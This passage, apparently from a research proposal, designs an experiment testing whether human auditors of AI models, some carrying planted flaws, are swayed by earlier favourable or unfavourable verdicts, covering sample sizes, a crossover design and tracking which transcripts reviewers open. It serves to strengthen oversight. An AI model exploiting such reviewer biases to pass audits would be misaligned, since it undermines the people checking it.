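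The experimenters should use models whose correct verdict is known. Some could have a planted flaw, as in the blind audit, and others none. The earlier verdicts should be right about as often as real ones probably are, which was not the case in most of the trials with AI judges. To avoid inventing verdicts, the experimenters could first ask several competent teams to assess each model and then use the cases on which the teams disagreed. Each of these cases would have a genuine favourable verdict and a genuine unfavourable one. The file would also have to contain everything those teams had seen.

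The obvious design assigns each reviewer to one condition. Suppose 30% of reviewers escalate after a favourable verdict and 50% after an unfavourable one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about 93 reviewers per group, or 279 for three groups. If METR still has about 35 employees, its entire staff would fill little more than a third of one group.

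A crossover design suits such a small profession better. Each reviewer judges several different files, some with a favourable earlier verdict, some with an unfavourable one and some with none. The experimenters rotate the conditions so that each file appears equally often in all three. They can then compare each reviewer's judgements across conditions, so differences in strictness between reviewers don't distort the result.

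Assuming that a reviewer's decisions on different files correlate at 0.3, about 69 reviewers would be enough for the main comparison if each judged one file with a favourable earlier verdict and one with an unfavourable one. Fewer than 20 might be enough if each judged four files in each condition and earlier verdicts influenced them all to a similar degree. Each reviewer would then judge 12 files, which would take six days at half a day per file.

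Reviewers who see different kinds of verdict on different files may guess the purpose of the experiment and try not to be influenced. The experimenters could include the earlier verdict among other routine details and ask reviewers at the end what they thought the study was about. Short files also leave out much of a real investigation. To recover some of it, each file could contain more transcripts than anyone has time to read, and the software could record which ones the reviewer opened. This would show whether a favourable verdict makes reviewers search less.

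Asking for a probability as well as a decision would make the test more sensitive, since a reviewer's estimate can rise without leading them to escalate. Researchers could later use the same files to compare protocols, for example by having half of the reviewers record a judgment before seeing the earlier verdict. Before involving human reviewers, they could test the material on AI judges at little cost, although the results wouldn't show how people would respond.
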